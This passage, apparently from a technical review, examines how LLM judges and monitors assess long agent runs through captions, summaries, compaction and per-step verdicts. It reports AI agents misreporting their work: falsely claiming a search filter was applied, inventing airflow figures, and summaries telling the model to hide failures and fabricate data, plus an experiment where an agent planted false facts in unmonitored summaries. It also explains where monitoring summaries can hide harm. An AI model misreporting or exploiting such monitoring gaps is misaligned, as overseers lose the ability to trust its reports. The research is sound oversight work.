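Pan and colleagues left the task out of their captioner's prompt because the captioner made up more details when given the task, describing things that would have been relevant but weren't on the page. This is a serious fault in evidence for a judge, since the invented details are likely to make a failed run look successful. CRATE's prompt tries to prevent this by telling the model not to add details that aren't visible just to match the task. Pan and colleagues give no figures for the effect, and CRATE's developers didn't test their system without the task, so it's unclear how much this matters with newer models.

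A captioner that isn't given the task may leave out details the judge needs. If it had been told that the user cared about the shape of the furniture, it would probably have described the tabletop. But a captioner that describes only details related to the task may leave out an unrequested action, such as adding something to a shopping cart.

CRATE's developers use a separate version, CRATE-S, to look for harm. Its captioner doesn't get the task and records clues related to safety instead. They tested it on 204 phone runs, half of them unsafe, and compared it with the same models reading the screenshots and actions directly. The published scores imply these counts:

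| Judge | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, screenshots | 25 of 102 | 12 of 102 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, notes | 68 of 102 | 25 of 102 |
| GPT-4o, screenshots | 53 of 102 | 31 of 102 |
| GPT-4o, notes | 92 of 102 | 68 of 102 |

With the notes, both models caught many more unsafe runs but also raised more false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 56% to 71%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 61% to 62%. GPT-4o with notes flagged two thirds of the safe runs as unsafe, which would make it hard to use where harm is rare.

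A possible compromise is to tell the captioner what to record without revealing which answer would count as success. For the used Mercedes search, a developer could ask "Which years does the filter show?" instead of "Is the filter set to 2004–2012?"

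## How faithful are written summaries of long runs?

A summary can replace whole steps of a run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs, while a caption replaces only one screenshot. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's staff rated nearly all of a model's summaries as good enough for detecting harm, but the company hasn't published how many harmful cases the summaries hid. Studies of agents that summarize their own history are less encouraging, because the summaries often omit or change something the agent needs to finish its task. These studies measure the agent's later work rather than a judge's verdict, so they are better evidence of what gets lost than of how many verdicts would change.

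### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

When Anthropic began offering a version of Claude that can operate a computer in October 2024, it needed a way to notice misuse. Some misuse isn't visible in any one interaction. A customer who has Claude click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a system that works in two stages:

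1. A model summarizes each interaction, which consists of everything sent to Claude in one call and Claude's answer. The interaction can contain up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and writes a report. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

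The instructions define tiers of harm with examples, and the tier the model assigns helps determine which cases people review. The instructions also tell the model to flag overtly harmful behavior that the definitions don't cover. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although nobody had listed such attempts.

A 400-token summary of 200,000 tokens is 0.2% of the original length. At the OSWorld-Pro rate of 2,600 tokens per step, 200,000 tokens is about 77 steps, which leaves about five tokens for each. That is too few to describe every step, so the model has to select the important ones.

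The citations let people check the original interactions. A reviewer first reads the report on a user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Which users get a closer look therefore depends on the summaries, but a person who has read some of the originals decides whether to act.

#### What the ratings measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) with the original interactions, some from real customers and some from staff deliberately testing the safeguards. They answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether each summary was accurate (nothing was invented) and complete (everything important was covered). They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm.

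"Mostly" counted as a pass, so some of these summaries had minor faults. The raters also worked for the company that built the system. They relied on the summaries, so they had good reason to want accurate ratings, but outside raters might have been stricter.

Sumers and colleagues don't report recall on harmful interactions, which is a bigger gap. If harm is rare, the summaries could omit it every time and still score 98% for completeness. This sample included deliberate misuse, so a failure that bad would probably have shown up, but completeness for the harmful interactions could still be well below 98%.

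The team measured precision and recall for the harm tiers in the user reports and used the results to improve the instructions, but published no figures. The measured recall could be too high, because reviewers started from the report and went to the originals only if they saw signs of a violation in it. If the summaries left out a harmful act, the reviewers might never have found it.

The method probably works better for repeated harm than for a single bad step. A click farm leaves traces in hundreds of interactions, and the report can still reveal it if some of the summaries are poor. A single fraudulent payment has to survive both stages. This matters to a developer who wants to use the same method on one long run, by summarizing it twenty steps at a time and then summarizing the summaries. (Judging each segment and combining the verdicts is a different method.)

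### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Agents run out of context too. When that happens, the software running the agent commonly asks a model to summarize the work so far, removes the older steps and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Because the agent continues working afterwards, researchers can measure how much the summary hurts its performance.

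In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task partway through and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then continued for at most as many further steps as the original run had taken. It solved an average of 56.7% of the tasks across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with summaries from the best one, Claude Opus 5 (2026).

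The summaries probably didn't cause all of these failures. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row, so some such tasks will have been included, and the agent would sometimes fail them even with its full history. The step limit is also strict. But the results differ sharply between kinds of work:

| Point at which the summary replaced the history | Web search tasks solved | Coding tasks solved |
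|---|---:|---:|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's progress is stored in the files it has edited, so it can recover much of what a summary omits. When Chen and colleagues gave the coding agent the edited files but no summary or history, it still solved 58% to 72% of the tasks. A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so it depends on the summary to preserve them. A judge given only a summary depends on it in the same way, unless it can also inspect the files.

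#### A good summary for an agent may be a bad one for a judge

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train agents on the principle that a summary should leave the agent's later behavior unchanged. If h is the full history, h̃ is the shortened one and π gives the probability of each possible next action, the summary should minimize

D_KL(π(· | h̃) ‖ π(· | h))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent would act exactly the same way with either history. For a judge, π would instead have to give the probability of each verdict.

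These aims can conflict. Suppose an agent tries to open a colleague's private files, gets an error and goes back to its task. The attempt may have no effect on what the agent does next, so a summary could omit it and still score perfectly on this measure. A judge looking for harm would then miss the most important step in the run. An agent may also fail because its summary left out a file path that no verdict depends on. The results of the compaction studies therefore can't be converted into error rates for judges.

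### Does each statement have a source?

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The resulting summaries mix what happened with the model's judgments about what should happen, and the agent can't tell the two apart.

Researchers ran agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, and checked 300 entries from the summaries of those runs, all of them decisions or open to-do items. Language models looked for a source for each entry in the tools' outputs or the previous summary. Going by the published percentages, they found no source for about 54 of the 300 entries (18%).

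Min and Chen also give much higher figures, based on 26,881 entries checked by Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text:

| Section of the summary | Entries with no source, according to Jev |
|---|---:|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

They call these upper bounds, and the true figures may be far lower. Jev's published accuracy implies that it marked about 137 of the 300 entries as having no source, two and a half times as many as the annotators did. The figure for user requests is also misleading because the user's instructions didn't count as a source, so an entry that correctly repeated them would count as unsupported. The ranking is more believable than the numbers. Summaries copy identifiers fairly reliably and contain more made-up content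 when they describe what remains to be done.

#### Support is easier to check than correctness

A judge can check whether an entry has a source just by finding the relevant output in the record. Checking whether the entry is correct may also require working out what the user meant and whether a plan will succeed. Min and Chen's annotators needed the rest of the run and the program that scores the task to decide whether an entry was correct.

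Two models answered both questions using only what was available when the summary was written. Their performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive entry higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Judge | Does the entry have a source? | Is the entry correct? |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jev | 0.905 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.792 | 0.639 |

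Only 24 entries were incorrect, so the figures for correctness are imprecise. A judge evaluating a finished run would also have an easier task, since it could see how the plans turned out.

Annotators considered 92.2% of the entries with a source correct, and 90.6% of those without one, so having a source barely predicted whether an entry was right. A model can quote a real output and draw the wrong conclusion from it, or make a sensible plan that no output mentions. A source check is still useful for a judge's summary, because any statement about what the agent did should have a source, even if a plan need not.

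Such a check can find statements added to the record but not steps that the summary left out. In this study, the previous summary also counted as a source, so an error in the first summary could look well supported in the second. The share of entries without a source fell from 29.2% in the first summary of a run to 12.6% in the third and later ones, but that doesn't mean the later summaries were more faithful. A developer preparing evidence for a judge should check every entry against the original log.

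### What tends to get lost

#### Failed attempts

Chen and colleagues found that when a summary left out earlier work, the agent often repeated that work until it ran out of steps. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a more controlled test, reported in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. At 590 points where an agent's history had been due for compaction, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue, either with its recent steps intact or with a summary in their place. With the summary, the agent's first action failed or was blocked about 11 percentage points more often, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls over the following actions.

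Min and colleagues can't say whether the summaries omitted the earlier attempts or the agent made poor use of what they contained. Either way, a judge can be badly misled if a summary leaves out a failed attempt. For the AgentRewardBench agent that falsely claimed to have applied a search filter, a summary that reads "the agent filtered the results" would remove the only evidence against the claim.

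#### Order and cause

A transcript shows the order of events, but a summary can obscure it. For example, a summary that reads "the agent changed the configuration, ran the tests and fixed a bug" leaves it unclear whether the agent tested the fix.

Min and colleagues found that agents lose track of their progress when a summary replaces their steps. They took runs that were ready to end and sampled the agent's next action. With the full history, the agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples. When the context was limited to 2,000 tokens, it did so in 44.6% with a summary and 77.2% with simple truncation, which kept the latest steps word for word. That context is tiny by current standards, but the comparison suggests that a judge should get the last few steps in full along with any summary of the earlier ones. Step numbers in the summary would also help.

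The instructions for writing the summary made a large difference. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, a revised prompt raised the success rate of an agent using Kimi K2.7 Code (2026) from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it reached without compaction. With MiniMax-M3 (2026), the gain was smaller, from 71.4% to 77.1%, and the agent remained below the 85.7% it reached without compaction. So some of the damage comes from poor instructions rather than from summarizing itself.

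#### Exact values

A readable summary can still lack an essential detail. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, give the example of a tool output that contains a file path, a status and a long report. The agent may need the exact path and status for its next action, but can fetch the report later. Their system therefore decides separately for each field whether to keep it word for word, summarize it, replace it with a pointer to the stored original, or leave it out.

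They also tested plain periodic summaries, with mixed results. On PinchBench, a collection of office, research and programming tasks, summaries raised the agent's score from 72.6 to 81.4. On the long web tasks of Odysseys, they lowered the average rubric score from 31.0% to 26.4%, and the share of tasks completed perfectly from 7.5% (15 tasks) to 5.0% (10 tasks). The field-by-field system did better on both, scoring 87.6 on PinchBench and completing 19.0% of Odysseys tasks perfectly. It also draws on past successful runs, so its lead isn't due only to keeping exact values.

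Summaries can also get a value wrong. In one of Min and Chen's runs, the agent had to add up payments to roommates. The summary listed "$531.00" for one of them, which didn't match the transactions, and the agent used that figure in its total. A judge with the same summary would have found the sum correct. The prompt in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, is meant to prevent such errors by having the model copy commands, identifiers, numbers and error messages verbatim.

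#### Doubts and how the agent settled them

Chen and colleagues found that summaries sometimes turn tentative evidence into a conclusion, and the agent then tends to stop too early. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a case in which a summary gave the wrong answer to a question the agent had already settled.

A user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without picking up stray line breaks. The agent wondered whether an extension could change what the program copies, found a way to do it, and decided to build it. Before it had written any of the code, its context filled up. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the run from that moment many times with different kinds of compaction:

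| What the agent had after compaction | Runs in which it built what it had planned |
|---|---:|
| Full history (no compaction) | 15 of 15 |
| The agent's visible text word for word, a list of its tool calls, and a tool for searching the old history | 24 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model wrote flatly that the change was impossible. The agent had worked out the solution in its private reasoning, which the software didn't show to the model writing the summary. The visible record contained more of the agent's doubts than of how it resolved them.

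The researchers chose this single case because compaction had already gone wrong there, so the numbers don't show how often this happens. The method in the second row is also their own. In these runs, the summary's account of the question had no clear link to whether the agent kept to its plan. But the case shows why a summarizer needs the agent's reasoning. A judge that read one of those 26 summaries would probably accept the agent's later statement to the user that the change couldn't be made.

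#### Rules and permissions

Summaries also drop rules that a judge needs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracks three rules against cheating in tasks where agents had to rebuild a program: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. A developer can easily fix this for a judge by attaching the user's original instructions.

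Permissions that change during a run are harder to preserve. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open-weight models do simulated office and coding tasks with a separate list of what they were allowed to do. In one run, a manager approved renaming something and withdrew the approval two steps later. The approval still stood in the summary, with a condition attached. When the agent continued from this summary, it did the renaming in two of four attempts.

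Such errors were rare. On tasks held back for testing, 1.3% of the summaries by gpt-oss-20b (2025) and 0.1% of those by Qwen3-8B (2025) contained an invented approval, and another 2.4% and 1.2%, respectively, contained an invented restriction. The real rates are probably higher, because Chu had models check only the summaries that a simple program flagged, and people who rechecked a sample found more errors than the models did. A judge that reads a summary with an invented approval would treat an unauthorized action as permitted.

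#### What the agent did and what it claimed

A log keeps an agent's statement that the tests passed separate from the tests' output. A summary can merge them into "the tests passed". If the agent never ran the tests, a judge reading that summary can't tell, and is hardly better off than Mohammadi's judge, which saw only the request and the final reply.

Agents can mistake claims in their own summaries for things they confirmed themselves. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, one agent wrote that it had confirmed earlier that there was no official way to change the copying, but it had only read this in the summary. Some agents tested the summary's details but tended to accept its conclusion about whether the change was possible.

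A summarizer can separate what the agent claimed from what happened by writing "the agent wrote that the tests passed" and citing the test output, or noting that there is none. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses summaries of coding runs to predict agents' benchmark scores. It tells the summarizing model to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer whether they were correct or what the agent was thinking. Leaving out the agent's thinking may go too far for a judge that needs to know about the agent's doubts, but quoting the agent's reasoning would solve that.

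### When the agent wrote the summary

If an agent compacts its context during a run, the developer may accidentally keep only the agent's own summary of the early steps. Suppose an agent works for 300 steps and compacts its context at step 200. A developer who saves only the final context gets a summary of the first 200 steps, followed by the last 100 steps. The file looks like a complete transcript and may fit easily into the judge's window, but the judge has to rely on the agent's own account for two thirds of the run.

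An honest summary can still be wrong. If the agent misread a table at step 40, it will probably repeat the misreading in its summary at step 200, and the table will no longer be there to check against. The summary and the agent's later work will agree because they share the same error.

Chu cites an OpenAI report that some summaries its models wrote during training contained instructions to hide failures and to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI's checks flagged 2.15% of the summaries by one model and 0.27% of those by another, and the company reported a lower rate after it improved its training. Chu also cites an experiment in which researchers had a coding agent act as if it were misaligned. The agent could put false facts into its summaries because nobody was monitoring them. These results come from training and from a deliberate attack, so they don't show how common deceptive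 summaries are in ordinary use.

Asking a model to check its own summary isn't reliable. Min and Chen built a filter that removes entries without a source before the agent sees them. When Jev did the checking, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose in all four of their tests. When the model checked its own summaries, the share rose in one test and fell in the other three. On AppWorld with MiniMax-M3, for example, the share was 55.4% without a filter, 62.5% with Jev and 50.0% with the model checking itself. When asked the same questions five times, the self-checking model changed its answers on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

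The software should save each action and observation to a raw log as it happens, before any compaction, and a judge or an independent summarizer should work from that log. The log should include the agent's reasoning where the provider makes it available. Many providers hide their hosted models' reasoning or show only a summary of it, so the agent's visible messages and tool calls may be the best remaining evidence of why it changed course.

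The full log is worth keeping for the judge even if it doesn't help the agent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested saving the full history to a file that the agent could read after compaction. This worked no better than an ordinary summary, and one model's score on a research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But the agent still had its files to work from, while a judge without the log may have no other evidence.

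The log should also include the agent's summaries, each marked at the step where it replaced the earlier context. They are good evidence of what the agent believed afterwards, though poor evidence of what happened. In one of Min and Chen's runs, a user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. Without the summary, a judge could see that the agent had sent too many titles but not why. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary. If a summary told the agent to hide a failure, a judge would also need the summary to see that instruction. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing long runs, records the turns at which the context was compacted and can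 link its reports to the full transcripts, so a reviewer can compare what the agent remembered with what it had done.

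## Can a run be judged in parts and the verdicts combined?

Judging steps or segments separately keeps most calls short and probably helps a judge find errors, though the best-known results may overstate the benefit. Combining a hundred verdicts into one for the whole run is harder. The simplest rule is to fail the run if any part fails, but with that many parts, even a judge that is rarely wrong about a single part will reject many sound runs. Some failures also don't show up in any single part.

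### A tree of verdicts

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, describe a framework for judging logs in parts. It treats a log as a tree of spans. The root is the whole run, the branches are agents and their steps, and the leaves are single calls to a model or a tool.

A judge first checks each leaf. For a model call, it scores how well the output follows instructions and how sound the reasoning is, each from 1 to 5. It also labels the output as a valid response, an avoided answer or an error. For a tool call, it scores how far the call achieved its purpose and checks for errors. A leaf fails if a score is below a set threshold or a label indicates a problem.

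Failures then pass up the tree. By default, a span s gets the verdict

v(s) = fail if at least one child of s fails, and pass otherwise

so one failed tool call fails its step, its agent and the run. A developer can follow a failure back down to the leaf that caused it and read the judge's explanation.

Other checks cover an agent's work as a whole: whether it followed its plan, whether its tool calls together covered the goal, whether it wasted calls, and whether its final output was complete.

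When assessing a leaf, the judge can get context from neighbouring spans, and a logged model call often contains the whole conversation up to that point. That history helps the judge understand the call, but it can make a leaf near the end of a run very long.

### The invented airflow figures

Madvil and colleagues give an example from TRAIL's web-search logs. The agent had to find the airflow, in cubic feet per minute, of two items tested on a YouTube channel. A search agent kept calling a scrolling tool with the wrong arguments, got errors, and reported that it couldn't find the numbers. The main agent then answered with two made-up figures.

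Annotators had marked four faults in this log:

| Fault | Checks of the whole agent | Checks of single calls |
|---|---|---|
| The searches found nothing relevant | caught | missed |
| The agent repeated failing calls without adapting | caught | missed |
| The agent called the scrolling tool with wrong arguments | missed | caught |
| The agent invented the figures | caught | caught |

The judge that assessed each call on its own couldn't see the repetition. A scrolling call failed in each of three consecutive steps, and in one of them the judge wrote that it had observed no repeated tool calls.

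The table also makes the last result look better than it was. The judge gave only 2 out of 5 to the call that produced the figures, but in the full log it praised the agent for having "responsibly provided approximate values". It also gave the final answer a 2, even though it wrote that the answer was correct. A developer who read these explanations would probably conclude that the figures were fine and the scores were wrong.

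The judge also gave only a 3 to the call in which the search agent honestly reported finding no numbers. Madvil and colleagues treat a 3 elsewhere in this log as showing that the judge caught the wrong arguments, so the 3 for this report was presumably also a failing score.

### How large is the gain on TRAIL?

Madvil and colleagues ran their framework on all of TRAIL with GPT-5.4 (2026) as the judge, and also gave the same model each log in a single call. They compared both sets of results with published ones, including those of *AgentCompass* (2025), which analyses logs in several stages.

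| Judge | Search logs: location | Search logs: joint | Search logs: category F1 | Bug-fixing logs: location | Bug-fixing logs: joint | Bug-fixing logs: category F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 in the framework | 0.823 | 0.616 | 0.547 | 0.860 | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.4, single call | 0.292 | 0.146 | 0.434 | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.504 |
| AgentCompass | 0.657 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.051 | 0.232 |
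| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single call | 0.546 | 0.183 | 0.389 | 0.238 | 0.050 | 0.148 |

In the single-call test, 6% of the search logs and 22.6% of the bug-fixing logs were too long for GPT-5.4, about seven logs in each set. The framework handled every log. The logs that were too long can't explain the gap in accuracy, because even if the single call's score of 0.070 counted them as zeros, leaving them out would raise it only to 0.090.

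Madvil and colleagues conclude that the limit is the evaluation method, not the model's ability. The framework may well be better at locating errors, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is 2.8 or 12 times better.

#### What "location accuracy" counts

Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that annotators had marked as errors. This is precision, so a judge could get a perfect score by flagging one obvious error per log and missing all the others.

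According to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), TRAIL's official scorer instead measures recall, the share of annotated error spans that the judge flagged. A judge could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably come from the official scorer, so the table may compare recall with precision. But Madvil and colleagues say they follow TRAIL's protocol, so they may have used the official scorer and described it wrongly. The number of spans the framework flagged would help settle this, but they don't report it.

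If the single-call scores measure precision, they are strangely low. GPT-5.4 scored 29% on the search logs and 7% on the bug-fixing logs, while flagging spans at random would score about 39% and 19%, because Deshpande and colleagues count errors in 383 of the 977 search spans and 192 of the 1,010 bug-fixing spans.

A likely reason is that the single-call judge often named a span next to the annotated one. TRAIL can record one interaction as a step, a model call and a tool call. Madvil and colleagues show a log in which the agent made the same malformed call several times. Annotators marked the tool call in two steps and the model call in the next two. A judge that always names the model call would miss half of these errors under the official scoring. The framework checks both kinds of call, so it can flag both, which guarantees a match.

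#### A rerun with a newer model

Sanayei and colleagues reduced this problem by converting the locations each judge named to a consistent kind of span before scoring. They compared a single call with Sauron, their own system, which treats each of TRAIL's 21 error categories as a separate criterion and searches the log for evidence. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Judge | Search logs: location | Search logs: joint | Search logs: category F1 | Bug-fixing logs: location | Bug-fixing logs: joint | Bug-fixing logs: category F1 |
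|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sauron | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Single call | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

The single call did much better than GPT-5.4 had, but it's unclear why, because the model, the conversion and possibly the measure all differ. Sauron's score for locating errors was 1.3 times the single call's on the search logs and twice the single call's on the bug-fixing logs. That is still a large gain, though some of it may come from searching the log rather than dividing up the work. Gandalf, another system in the same test, worked through the criteria in two batches and located errors about as well as the single call (0.53 and 0.24).

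Sauron cost $841 for the whole benchmark, compared with $405 for the single call. Dividing the work by error category can mean reading the same material many times, because a judge may have to read the entire log to rule out a category.

#### Translated labels

The framework doesn't use TRAIL's error categories, so another model translates its scores and explanations into them. This step affects the joint accuracy and the category F1, and Madvil and colleagues don't report how accurate it is. The translation may have lowered the framework's results relative to the single-call judges, which got the list of categories in their prompt.

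Still, the framework's joint accuracy on the bug-fixing logs (0.638) is hard to reconcile with Sauron's 0.10. Madvil and colleagues complain that TRAIL's categories overlap. In one log, annotators labelled the same behavior as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". In another, an annotator said the agent had repeated a search with empty input, but it had made two different searches, and the second was a sensible correction.

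Category F1 is probably the best measure of how much the framework helps, because it counts both false alarms and misses and doesn't depend on which span a judge names. With GPT-5.4, the framework raised it from 0.434 to 0.547 on the search logs and from 0.504 to 0.698 on the bug-fixing logs. Sauron's gains over a single call were similar (0.07 and 0.21), so two groups found a moderate benefit with different systems. TRAIL's public leaderboard can't be used to check the framework's results, because in August 2026 it still listed only entries from May 2025.

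### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a sound part with probability a, and its mistakes on different parts are independent. It passes all n parts of a sound run with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the any-failure rule rejects the run with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of 1% per part and 100 parts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table gives the share of sound runs the rule would reject at other lengths and error rates:

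| False alarm rate per part | 10 parts | 30 parts | 100 parts | 300 parts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 100% |

To reject only 5% of sound runs with 100 parts, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one part in 1,950. The number of checks also matters. The Deepchecks framework makes four judgments on each model call and two on each tool call, so a run with 50 of each involves 300 judgments.

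A test on short runs can easily hide this problem. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs were only about six steps long and couldn't rule out a false alarm rate of 3.6% per run. If that were the true rate and it grew with length as in the formula, the step-checking judge would reject 46% of sound 100-step runs. False alarms also depend on the model. Mohammadi found that Llama 3.1 8B (2024), given the same instructions to check each step, flagged all 100 clean runs.

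A judge's mistakes aren't independent in practice. If it mistakes one agent's harmless habit for a failure, it may flag that agent's runs twenty times each and other agents' runs not at all. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs, so the any-failure rule rejects fewer than 63% of sound runs. With a 1% false-alarm rate per part, the share of sound runs rejected could be anywhere from 1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same runs, to 100%, if each run had exactly one.

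Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, measured the effect on agents answering questions. After each tool call, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) estimated the probability that the run would succeed. The researchers flagged a run if any estimate fell below 0.4, a rule meant to flag at most 40% of successful runs. On HotpotQA questions, the rule flagged 60% of successful runs and 84% of failed ones.

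#### Perfect verdicts can still fail good runs

Under the any-failure rule, even a judge that assessed every part correctly could reject most runs. Deshpande and colleagues found at least one error in 144 of TRAIL's 148 logs. Madvil and colleagues counted 44 logs that people rated 3.5 or higher out of 5 overall despite annotated errors. In one log with a perfect overall rating, the only annotated error was a missing tag at the end of a plan. The framework detected this error and would fail the whole run for it.

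Other collections have the same problem. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports errors in 67.7% of 2,790 research runs, even though failed searches and tentative hypotheses didn't count as errors.

The any-failure rule works better when the parts are a few well-defined requirements. The judge in Odysseys applied it to about six criteria per task and rejected few successful runs. Each criterion was something the user needed, whereas a typical step in a log may contain a flaw that doesn't matter to the user.

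### Other ways to combine the verdicts

#### Counting failures

A developer can require several failed parts before failing the run. Suppose the judge has a false alarm rate of 1% per part and catches a serious error 90% of the time. With 100 parts and independent mistakes, the results would be:

| Flagged parts needed to fail the run | Sound runs failed | Runs with one serious error failed |
|---:|---:|---:|
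| 1 | 63% | 96% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 24% |

Requiring three flags removes most of the false alarms but also misses three quarters of the runs with a single serious error. This could be acceptable for spotting sloppy work, which tends to leave many flaws. It's a bad way to look for harm, because a single payment to the wrong account is enough to cause it.

Madvil and colleagues offer a version in which a span fails when more than a set share of its children fail. They also offer two rules based on the structure of the log. In the first, only certain kinds of span count, such as model calls, so tool errors don't make the parent span fail. In the second, a span fails only if all its children fail, which suits an agent that tries three sources and needs just one to work.

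#### Setting the threshold on good runs

Sadhuka and colleagues avoid the assumption of independence by setting the threshold on whole runs:

1. Collect runs that are known to be good and have the judge score every part.
2. Record the worst score in each run.
3. Choose a threshold that only a small share of these worst scores would cross, such as 5%.

Setting the threshold on good runs accounts for the number of chances each run has to trigger a false alarm, regardless of how the judge's mistakes are related. To be 95% confident that the rule will flag at most 5% of good runs, a developer needs at least 59 good runs. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 299. The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so a threshold set on 20-step runs may be wrong for 200-step runs.

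However, the judge catches fewer failures this way. On HotpotQA, with the limit again at 40%, this procedure flagged 12% of the successful runs and 36% of the failed ones. Scoring parts from 1 to 5 could make the problem worse. If more than 5% of successful runs contain a part with a score of 1, which could easily happen when tool calls fail, no useful threshold is left.

The full version of their method uses the whole series of scores. It learns from labelled runs how likely such a series is among failed runs (p₀) and successful runs (p₁), and flags a run when the ratio

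M = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

crosses a threshold set in the same way. This caught 78% of the failed runs and flagged 31% of the successful ones. It needed a few hundred labelled runs, and the tasks were questions and mathematics problems, so it may need more data for long agent runs that vary a lot.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also finds that, on most of the datasets, some other way of combining step scores works better than judging a run by its worst step. Its detector measures how far the agent's internal activations at each step are from those in successful runs, and judges the run by the step furthest from them.

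#### Weighting by severity

A developer could instead give each flagged error a weight, for example 1 for low severity, 3 for medium and 10 for high, and fail a run that reaches 10 points. A run would then fail for one high-severity error but not for one missing tag. In TRAIL, about 44% of the errors in agents' outputs, such as bad formatting, had a low impact.

But ten trivial errors would also fail the run. If that's unwanted, the developer can judge the run by its most severe error alone. Harm should probably have its own rule, so that it counts no matter how high the threshold is or how much of the other work was good.

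Severity is also hard to judge from one part. A wrong date in a search may not matter if the agent corrects it, but it does if the agent books a flight for that date. Even people with the whole log rate severity inconsistently. In Madvil and colleagues' example of the malformed calls, annotators rated the same error as medium in two steps and low in a third. Rosset and colleagues also found that their verifier agreed with people less often about the quality of an agent's process than about its outcome. They attribute this to process being more subjective.

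#### A second look at flagged parts

Another option is to check each flagged part again with more of the surrounding log. If the second check wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per part, and the any-failure rule rejects 10% of sound 100-part runs instead of 63%. Since the judge flags few parts, this requires few extra calls.

Asking the same question again may not achieve this, because a model can repeat its mistake. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the step-checking judge. The majority verdict caught 84.3% of the faults, compared with 85.7% for a single verdict, and flagged one clean run, where the single verdict had flagged none. The second check should therefore have new information, such as the steps that followed.

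#### A final judge

A final judge can read all the partial verdicts and their explanations and decide whether the whole run succeeded. Unlike a fixed rule, it can recognize that an error at step 12 no longer mattered after step 15, or that five flags describe the same problem. Madvil and colleagues suggest this use of the explanations but leave it for future work.

The final judge depends on what the earlier judges wrote. In the airflow example, it would read that the agent had responsibly provided approximate values and that the final answer was correct, so it might overrule the low scores and pass the run. It should therefore get at least the task, the final answer and the original text of the flagged parts.

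A developer can also avoid giving the whole run a single pass or fail. Wang and colleagues score an OSWorld-Pro run by the percentage of subgoals the agent completed. If a task has 13 subgoals, one wrong verdict changes the score by about 8 percentage points instead of reversing the result. This score works well for comparing agents but less well for deciding whether to trust a particular run, since an agent could complete 12 of 13 subgoals and miss the only one the user cared about.

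Trying several rules for combining the partial verdicts takes little extra compute, because the judge doesn't have to produce the verdicts again. The developer should choose a rule using one set of labelled runs and test it on another.

### What no single part shows

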